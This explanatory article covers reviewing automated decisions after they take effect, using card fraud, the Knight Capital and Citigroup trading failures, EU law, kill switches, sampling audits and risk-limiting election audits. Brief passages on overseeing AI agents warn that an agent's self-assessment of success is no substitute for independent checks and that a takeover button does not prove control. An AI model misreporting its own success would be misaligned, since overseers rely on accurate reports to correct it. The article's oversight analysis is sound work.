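# Overseeing machine-speed decisions after they take effect

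## What it means to oversee decisions after they take effect

When someone pays by card, scoring software at the bank that issued the card decides in a fraction of a second whether to approve the payment, before any employee sees it. Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to order a €400 phone from an online shop. The software rates the payment as ordinary and approves it, and the shop ships the phone. Five weeks later, the cardholder sees the purchase on her statement and disputes it. A person at the bank then looks at the decision for the first time and has to work out whether the payment was fraudulent, whether the bank can get the money back, who bears the loss if it can't, and whether the software is still approving similar payments.

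After-the-fact review is any check, by a person or a machine, of a decision that has already taken effect. Social media platforms depend on it when they remove posts automatically and hear appeals later. So do market regulators who review the previous day's algorithmic trades, welfare agencies whose computers decide that people owe money, and companies that let AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks on their own) run commands. If a bank had a clerk check every card payment first, it would lose the speed for which people use cards, so it accepts that some wrong decisions will reach customers before anyone checks them. Whether the later check still gives control or only records a loss depends on how quickly someone notices the error and how much of it they can still undo.

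### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in a machine's decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the decision before it takes effect, as when a loan officer signs off a mortgage that software has scored. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the machine runs unsupervised.

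Engineers who worked on remote manipulators and industrial plants in the 1960s and 1970s already had this idea. They called it supervisory control, in which the machine runs its own cycle of sensing and acting while a person sets its goals, watches it and occasionally takes over. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writing about undersea vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels of automation. At level five the computer acts only if the human approves. At level six it tells the human what it is about to do, in time for the human to stop it. At level seven it does the whole job and reports afterwards. People now use "on the loop" for both level six and level seven, although the supervisor's job is very different at level seven, where it is too late to veto the action.

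The loop phrases are best known from the debate over autonomous weapons. The US military issued its policy on these weapons in November 2012 and replaced the text in January 2023. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The glossary doesn't define the loop phrases, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches them to these categories: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons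 a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons a human out of the loop.

These definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to the think-tank paper *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover targeting software as well as the drone or missile that strikes. Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions over replacing them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

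The words in the 2023 directive that matter most for review after the fact are "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which imply that a human will still have time to act. Yet the directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from its extra round of senior approval, including those that defend bases and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", when the operator has the least time to intervene. There is a case for the exemption, since it covers only equipment as targets and a slow defence against missiles would be of little use. But the operator may still not have enough time to use a veto.

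A card payment is approved before anyone could read the amount, so a person "on the loop" of card payments can only review them afterwards. This second meaning, review after the fact, is the subject from here on. Whether a review is live or late also depends on what is being reviewed. The bank's investigator is five weeks late for the €400 phone, but if the same thief has a list of 300 other card numbers and has so far used ten, the investigator still has time to protect the remaining 290.

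### Six steps from a wrong decision to a better system

For the investigator to control anything, someone must record the decision, notice that it was wrong, work out why, stop further errors, repair the damage and change the system.

Keeping a record comes first because nobody can recreate it later. The bank has to keep the amount, the shop, the device, the score and the version of the software that produced the score. Without these details, it has only the conflicting accounts of the cardholder and the shop, and it cannot search for similar payments. A system's own account of its work is a poor substitute for this record. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, insist that a check must compare the actual state of the world with what the user asked for, rather than rely on the same model's assessment of whether it succeeded.

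Someone then has to notice the error. In the card case, the victim notices because the loss appears on her statement. The five weeks between the approval and her call are the detection delay. Other automated decisions leave the people they affect with no such evidence. A job applicant whom software ranks near the bottom of a list, for example, may never learn that software was involved. If no one notices the error, the remaining steps never begin, however good the record is.

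Diagnosis determines whether a wrong decision was an isolated error or part of a wider problem. When a bank's software approves a fraudulent payment, the thief may have been lucky once, or the software may be missing a whole pattern of fraud, such as first-time orders shipped to parcel lockers. A bank that skips diagnosis refunds the cardholder and keeps approving the same kind of fraud. It may also overreact and block payments to every electronics shop.

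The next step is to stop the errors, which often can't wait for a full diagnosis. The bank cancels the card, and if the problem is wider, it tightens or suspends the rule that let the payment through. The exposure window is the time from the first wrong decision until someone stops or corrects the system. It can be much longer than the detection delay for any one case, because noticing an error does not end it. The Department of Defense requires that its AI systems can be disengaged or deactivated when they show unintended behaviour. But someone must also know when to do this and have the authority to do it, and Zhu and Cai count it as an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

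Repair corrects the harm a decision did to people. Without it, the bank may learn a great deal from the case while the cardholder remains €400 out of pocket. The last step, changing the system, means retraining the software, moving a threshold, or rewriting the instructions for staff who work with it. Without that change, the bank keeps paying for the same mistake, and review becomes a permanent expense. Someone must also have a reason to make the change, so it matters whether the system has an accountable operator, the identifiable person or firm that answers for what it does.

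For AI agents, the later steps are also the least proven. In the evidence Zhu and Cai examined, researchers and companies had documented agents' growing abilities more convincingly than their recovery from failure or the independent checking of their results.

### Errors, rates and remedies

The approved phone order is a false negative, a harmful case that the system let through. If the software had refused the cardholder's own attempt to buy a phone on holiday, that would have been a false positive, a harmless case that it blocked. A bank can almost always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

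When a payment is approved, nobody knows whether it is fraudulent. That becomes known later, when the cardholder disputes the charge and the bank confirms the fraud, and this later finding is the payment's label. Banks use labels to count their errors and to train the next version of the software, so a late or wrong label harms both the count and the training.

The base rate is the share of all payments that are actually fraudulent, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are. The two are easy to confuse, and the gap between them decides how reviewers spend their days. Take invented but plausible figures: one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the software flags 80% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. Out of a million payments it flags 800 frauds and 9,990 honest purchases. Precision is 800 divided by 10,790, or about 7%. In general, with base rate *b*, a share *d* of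 harmful cases flagged and a share *f* of harmless cases flagged,

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If fraud were ten times as common, the same software would have a precision of about 45%. So a reviewer who finds that 13 of every 14 alerts are honest purchases can't conclude that the software is bad. Fraud may just be rare, though the reviewer will still get bored checking so many false alerts.

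Repair takes two forms. Reversal restores the state before the decision, as when the bank takes the €400 back from the shop and returns it to the cardholder's account. Compensation covers the harmed person's loss but leaves the decision's effect in place, as when the bank refunds her from its own funds and the shop keeps the payment. The two look the same to the cardholder, but compensation leaves the bank with a loss. Reversal corrects only the accounts. The thief still has the phone, and the shop has now lost both the phone and the payment for it. Reversal is also possible only until finality, the point after which the system that carried a payment or trade can no longer undo it. After that, the only options are compensation or a new transfer in the other direction.

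### What European law requires

Two EU laws deal directly with people and automated decisions, but they assign duties differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A single refused card payment may well fall below that threshold.

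The right does not apply when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For many of the decisions companies automate, the right to avoid automated decisions therefore becomes a right to have a human review them afterwards. This right covers the notice step badly, because the person has to know that there is something to contest.

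Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which the AI system is in use", as quoted in INNOQ's *Article 14 — Human Oversight*. Under paragraph 4 of *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system. These abilities roughly match the steps of noticing, stopping and repairing, but the list gives the affected person no appeal. It also wouldn't help the cardholder, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes software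 that detects financial fraud.

These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported that an amending regulation, which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028. How much Article 14 will achieve is already in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers neglects two causes of automation bias, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. Even if the provider warns about over-reliance, for example, the employer decides how many cases an hour a reviewer must clear. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt how well anyone could enforce a duty to enable awareness of automation bias.

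### Why a human presence is not enough

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' use of personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a person to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes, and that it should not serve to deflect blame from the system. The report cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell markedly, whatever their experience. The report also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the program's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is weaker evidence, because officers would also often agree with a program that was usually right.

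Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm used in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined how much help they got. Formally, there was a human in the loop for every decision, because advisers had the power to override the algorithm. But they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

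The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the decision, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS concentrates on live oversight, because a person who acts before an output takes effect can prevent the harm. It has reservations about checking samples afterwards, which may find the damage too late or miss it.

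That preference is sound where a live check is possible, but live checks have a weakness that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the machine is doing it well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A later reviewer is in a somewhat better position. The bank's investigator has more time than the software's half-second, and she knows that the cardholder denies the purchase, which the software's data could not have included. She can also compare 50 similar payments.

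Of the four conditions, information usually becomes easier to get with time, but intervening becomes harder because some of the effects may be irreversible. Delay doesn't improve the other two, freedom to overrule and fitting intentions. The Polish advisers' troubles came from their caseloads and managers, so an appeals desk with the same caseload and managers would have the same troubles.

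## Knight Capital and how fast losses grow before anyone can stop them

How much a late reviewer can still do depends on how fast the harm builds up. A simple model shows the relationship:

loss = *h* × (*D* + *S*) × (1 − *r*)

Here *h* is the harm per second, *D* is the detection delay, *S* is the time it takes to stop the system once someone has noticed, and *r* is the share of the harm that is recoverable when repair begins. *D* + *S* is the exposure window. Suppose a thief with stolen card numbers spends €40 a minute. If the bank notices after two hours and needs another hour to block the cards, the thief spends €7,200. If the bank then gets half of that back, it loses €3,600.

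A longer delay usually allows more losses to build up and also lowers *r*, the share that can be recovered. Shops ship the goods, thieves move the money on, and the buyer in a mistaken trade sells the shares to someone else. If the bank took six hours instead of three and could then recover only a quarter of the money, it would lose €10,800, three times what it would lose with the shorter delay.

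These quantities play out over hours or weeks in card fraud, but can do so in minutes in share trading. The best-documented case is the morning that nearly destroyed the American broker Knight Capital.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, an automatic router called SMARS, split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed what happened to this router on August 1, 2012 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

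The trouble began years earlier with a routine called Power Peg. It included a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27 Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

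At about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight employees. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The emails gave Knight a chance to fix the fault before the runaway trading started.

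When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it and kept sending child orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it could not pass this on to the router.

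Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened. The detection delay was therefore short, although they did not immediately realize how serious the problem was. *S* took up most of the 45 minutes. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades had gone through, fell behind when volumes were high, and did not display position limits. Knight also had no procedure telling its engineers when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

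In one attempted repair, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. They guessed that the new code was at fault, which was reasonable because a fault that appears on the first day of new software usually lies in that software. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. Because the engineers were testing their guess on a live market, their mistake increased *h*.

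By the time Knight stopped the router, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks. In the other 74 it was short by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Over 2,700 seconds, that comes to about 1,480 executions and $170,000 of eventual loss per second. In *The New York Times* the next day, Popper (2012) put the cost at "$10 million a minute", about the same rate. These figures are averages, and the pace probably rose after the failed repair. No one could have read the loss off a screen at the time, because most of it depended on what happened after the router stopped, as Knight sold the unwanted shares and bought back the ones it owed. Knight lost about seven cents for every dollar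 of unwanted position.

Knight's final trading cost was $461.1 million, and the firm took a further charge of $143 million for its weaker brand and competitive position, according to Wagner (2012), *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*. Knight survived only because investors put in $400 million on August 6, according to ABI's *Knight Says Company May Suffer More Losses from Trade Error*.

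### Why the exchanges let most of the trades stand

Exchanges can cancel trades that are "clearly erroneous", but the rules left Knight with a very small *r*. The SEC had approved fixed thresholds for cancellation in September 2010, after the "flash crash" of May 6 that year, when the market briefly plunged. When an event affected more than 20 stocks and the separate rules for trading pauses did not apply, exchanges would cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price, usually the last sale before the disruption.

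On the day of Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six securities: Wizzard Software, China Cord Blood, E-House, American Reprographics, Quicksilver Resources, and rights in the Reaves Utility Income Fund. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* lists these securities with their price cut-offs. Wizzard's shares had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14 in the morning. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 or more, which is 30% above $3.60, so anyone who had sold the shares to Knight at $4.60 kept the money.

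Most of Knight's trades were nowhere near the threshold for cancellation. The SEC found 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A firm that repeatedly buys at prices 10% too high will ruin itself, but each purchase looks like an ordinary trade on a volatile morning. The problem was the total of these trades, but the cancellation rules applied to each price separately.

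Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, thought the rules were too strict. "If it was an error, you should be able to fix an error," he told a conference, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, disagreed, saying in Financial Planning's *Schapiro* that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes across the market.

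Schapiro had the better argument. When a card payment is reversed, the shop that loses the money can at least check its own records. Cancelling millions of share trades takes them from strangers who had no way of knowing they were trading with a broken router, and some of them would already have made further trades relying on the first. After the flash crash, exchanges had cancelled only trades more than 60% away from the reference price, under a process that market participants could not follow. A 30% threshold is somewhat arbitrary too, but traders knew it in advance and could decide whether to keep trading.

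A year later, Goldman Sachs recovered far more of its money than Knight had. On August 20, 2013, a configuration error sent about 16,000 of its options orders to exchanges, all priced at $1, and about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* puts the potential loss at $500 million and the actual loss at about $38 million, because the options exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. In the model's terms, *r* was about 92%. Thousands of orders at the same $1 price are much easier to recognise as a mistake than Knight's trades were. How much a firm can recover therefore depends on the rules and the kind of error, as well as on time.

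US regulators have since relied less on cancelling trades. Under *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, most trades during normal market hours can no longer be reviewed as clearly erroneous. Automatic price bands now block trades too far from a stock's recent price before they happen, and FINRA argued in a filing with the SEC that these bands already gave similar protection. Price bands alone would not have saved Knight, since most of its trades were at believable prices.

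### Limits that act before an order leaves

Knight needed a limit on its own total exposure, and US law already required one. The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010).

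Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group, but it had no check on the router, SMARS. Even a crude comparison between the orders entering and leaving SMARS would have shown that something was wrong, since the 212 parent orders led to an average of almost 19,000 executions each.

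Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were sufficient. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not examine whether other systems could send mistaken orders. It took the last step of review, changing the system, but the change was too narrow to prevent a different failure ten months later.

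WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The trading loss was much larger and had already given other brokers a reason to check their servers.

The failure also popularized the idea of a kill switch, which cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. At an SEC roundtable afterward, industry participants proposed that exchanges should operate them. The benefit depends on what triggers the switch. A switch that a person has to press shortens *S*, but the person must first notice the problem and be confident enough to act. Knight's staff might well have hesitated, because for much of the 45 minutes they didn't know which system was at fault. A switch triggered by a preset threshold shortens *D* as well.

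### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading business had many of the automatic limits that Knight had lacked. On May 2, 2022, a British public holiday, a trader there wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated and each published a *Final Notice* (2024).

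The trader checked the figure before going on, but the feed that supplied the index price was down, and the software used −1 as the price. The field the trader relied on therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The trader dismissed all the soft ones without scrolling. One of them concerned the total value of the basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the value. A second pop-up then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

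The hard blocks and other automatic controls did much better, as the FCA's figures show:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

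The basket traded for just under 14 minutes, during which Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within the first five minutes. The bank lost $48 million, or about $58,000 per second. The loss could have been far worse, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the whole day, which kept *h* down and gave people time to notice.

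Two teams were supposed to watch for such errors, and neither stopped this one. The usual monitoring desk was on leave and had handed its work to another desk eight minutes before the first pop-up. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find the cause. The second team's software had filtered out most of the relevant alerts. The team sent an email at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

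The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while looking at a risk report for another reason, and needed several attempts to cancel the orders, finally succeeding at 9:10. Most of the time Citigroup was exposed passed before anyone noticed the mistake, whereas most of Knight's was spent trying to stop the system. Staff were watching at both firms, but those at Knight could not find the cause, and those at Citigroup did not connect the alerts in front of them with the market they were discussing.

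Citigroup's hard blocks were also poorly set. The limit on order value was $2 billion per stock, so a basket of several hundred stocks could pass it and still be far too large. The bank's New York desk had introduced a block on the total value of a basket in May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the bank had not extended it to London. According to the FCA, that block would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added the block in London eleven days after the incident, and the two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

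### When a limit stops the wrong thing

Automatic halts can also cause losses. Citigroup's trader was selling shares to offset the risk of a client's order, and if a block had wrongly stopped a sale, the bank would have carried that risk while prices moved. A broker that shuts down its router leaves its customers' orders unfilled. Joyce had strong reason to want a kill switch, but he warned that there were things to consider "before you just hit the big red button" and that a problem in one trading area should not shut down a whole firm.

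False alarms also lead people to weaken the limits, and a limit that staff can lift under pressure gives about as much protection as a pop-up warning. Citigroup's system suspended trading in a stock when its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised that threshold to 15%, and it did not review the new setting until after the 2022 incident. At Goldman in 2013, automatic blocks stopped options orders when messages went out too fast, and staff repeatedly lifted the blocks, both before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. The SEC found in 2015 that the employees responsible did not fully understand the firm's policies on these blocks.

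These are good reasons to choose limits carefully, but not to do without them. A halt can cover just one router or account, and it can be brief. The 2010 rules paused trading in a stock for five minutes after a 10% price move. Schapiro credited such pauses with limiting the effect of Knight's failure, in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012). Citigroup's system suspended most of its orders without cancelling them, so the monitoring desk could have released them if they had been genuine. A mistaken halt also costs far less than a failure like Knight's. If each mistaken halt cost a firm like Knight $1 million, an invented but not unreasonable figure, 460 of them would cost as much as one failure on the scale of August 1.

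Knight could also have set a higher limit. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second, before anyone watching the screen could have reacted. That limit might have been too tight for an automatic halt, because the account also held other positions. But at the same average pace, a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds, with an eventual loss of around $7 million. A machine could have applied such a limit within a second, using the same information that senior staff had when they saw the positions build up at the opening and still had to find out what they meant.

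## How sampling audits work and which errors they miss

A position limit would have caught Knight's fault because the faulty trades added up to one large number. Many wrong decisions, such as wrongly refusing a loan or removing a harmless post, don't make any total look unusual, and someone has to examine the decision itself to find the mistake. A company whose software makes a million decisions a day can't pay people to examine them all, so its auditors check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

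### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share *p* of all decisions is wrong and an auditor picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a 1 − *p* chance of being correct, so the chance that every pick is correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor therefore finds at least one error with a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, an auditor who checks a sample of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of drawing a sample with no errors in it. Checking 3,000 reduces that chance to 5%.

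An auditor who finds no errors in *n* cases can still work out how high the error rate might be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. With no errors in 3,000 cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. After 60 operations without complications, a surgeon can be 95% confident that the complication rate is below about 5%, but can't rule out a rate of 3%.

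The rule of three gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. When a side effect first appears after a drug has gone on sale, regulatory guidance has drug companies assign it a frequency by applying the rule to the earlier trials, which can make the side effect look more common than it is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Sampling is likely to miss very rare errors. If one decision in a million is wrong, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including an error. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about three million decisions. A clean sample is also evidence only about the set of decisions it came from. If the company updates its software on Friday, a clean sample from Thursday doesn't show whether Saturday's decisions are correct.

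### Choosing which decisions to check

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the auditors divide the decisions into groups, such as small and large payments, and draw a random sample from each. Risk-based sampling checks more of the decisions that seem likely to be wrong. It finds more errors for the same effort, but the error rate in the sample doesn't represent the rate across all decisions, so the auditors have to correct for the uneven selection when they estimate the overall rate.

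They do so by giving each audited case a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a company's software makes 1,000,000 decisions, and a monitoring program flags 10,000 of them as doubtful. The auditors check 1,000 decisions from each group:

| Group | Decisions | Audited | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
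| Not flagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 990 | 1,980 |

Without the weights, the 202 errors found in 2,000 checks would imply that 10% of all decisions are wrong. The weighted estimate is 3,980 errors, or about 0.4%, and half of them are in decisions that the monitoring program did not flag. Auditors who had checked only flagged cases would have found many errors but not known about the other half.

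The estimate for the unflagged decisions is very rough, however. Two errors in 1,000 checks are compatible with anywhere from about 240 to 7,100 errors in that group, while the range for the flagged decisions is only about 1,750 to 2,250. If the auditors mainly wanted the total number of errors, the best split of their 2,000 checks would have been about 170 flagged and 1,830 unflagged, which would have reduced the total's margin of error by almost a quarter. Few managers would choose that split without doing the arithmetic, because reviewers would spend most of their time confirming correct decisions.

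Hospital researchers face the same problem. A Dutch study, *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units*, included extra records of patients who had died. Reviewers found 744 adverse events (harm from the care itself) in 7,926 records, about nine per 100. After weighting, surgical adverse events occurred in 3.6% of admissions and other adverse events in 2.1%.

Weighting works only if every decision has some chance of selection. It cannot correct for a group that the auditors never check, and people who learn which cases are exempt may take advantage of the exemption.

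### Election audits that finish before the result is final

Machines count most US ballots, and American election officials have developed a sampling audit, called a risk-limiting audit, to check the reported winner against the paper ballots. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains the method. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported winner lost. With a limit of 10%, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong result, whether a software bug, a broken scanner or fraud caused it.

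Officials first make sure that nobody has added, lost or altered ballots. They also need a manifest, which lists how many ballots each box or batch holds, so that they can find any ballot the random draw selects. They then generate random numbers in public. For Texas's first statewide risk-limiting audit, in November 2026, officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). Nobody planning to tamper with ballots could have known beforehand which ones the auditors would pull.

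In the simplest version, auditors draw one ballot at a time, read it by hand and update a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the reported winner has 60% of the valid votes. The auditors allow a small margin and test for 59%. Each vote for the winner multiplies the score by 2 × 0.59, or 1.18, and each vote for anyone else multiplies it by 2 × 0.41, or 0.82. If the score rises above 9.9, the audit stops and the reported result stands. If it falls below 0.011, officials count every ballot by hand. Otherwise the auditors draw another ballot.

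The guarantee comes from the two multipliers. If the race were a tie, both would be equally likely and their average would be exactly 1, so the score would have no tendency to grow. Its chance of ever reaching 9.9 would be about one in ten, and lower if the reported winner had actually lost.

The number of ballots auditors must examine depends mostly on how close the race was. When the result is right, they can expect to examine about 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%. The size of the electorate hardly matters. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where voters cast 13.7 million ballots.

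If the voting system records how it read each ballot, auditors can compare those readings with the paper and need far fewer ballots in a close race. With a 10% risk limit and no discrepancies, the number of ballots they need is 4.8 divided by the margin, where the margin is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots cast. A 52–48 result takes 120 ballots instead of 3,860. Discrepancies increase the number. In the same race, each ballot that the machine counted for the winner but that actually shows a vote for the loser adds 175 ballots to the audit.

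*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that only a full hand count can change the winner, because overturning a result based on a sample alone could replace a correct result with a wrong one. In Colorado's 2026 midterms, officials also had time to correct a wrong result before anyone took office. The state announced on November 19 that its audit had confirmed the results, and county boards had until November 25 to approve their final tallies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

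Most states don't offer this guarantee. MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* counts seven that require risk-limiting audits and 36 that require traditional ones, which often check a fixed share of ballots or precincts. Because a fixed share doesn't change with the margin of victory, it may be too small for a close race and far larger than necessary for a landslide.

An audit can confirm a wide lead from a small sample of ballots. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won the audited Senate race by 12 percentage points, and the simple method above would need only a few hundred ballots, on average, to confirm a lead of that size. The former CBS correspondent Lara Logan misunderstood this when she called the audit "worse than useless" for covering only a fraction of the ballots and demanded a check of every one. She also wanted officials to check whether the voters were eligible. Neither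 a risk-limiting audit nor the full hand count it might lead to can establish that, because both check only how the ballots in the boxes were counted.

Auditing many races at once can still take a lot of work. Georgia checked 20 contests after the 2026 midterms and hand-counted more than a million ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

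### How platforms estimate what people see

Social media companies can't hold a post for two weeks before publishing it. People have already seen the post by the time the companies' auditors judge it, so the companies use sampling to estimate how much prohibited material gets past their software.

Meta samples views instead of posts, because one prohibited post may reach a million people and another nobody. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that the company draws a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram, has reviewers label the content shown, and calculates the share of views that broke its rules. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts that share at 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, or about 20 views in every 10,000.

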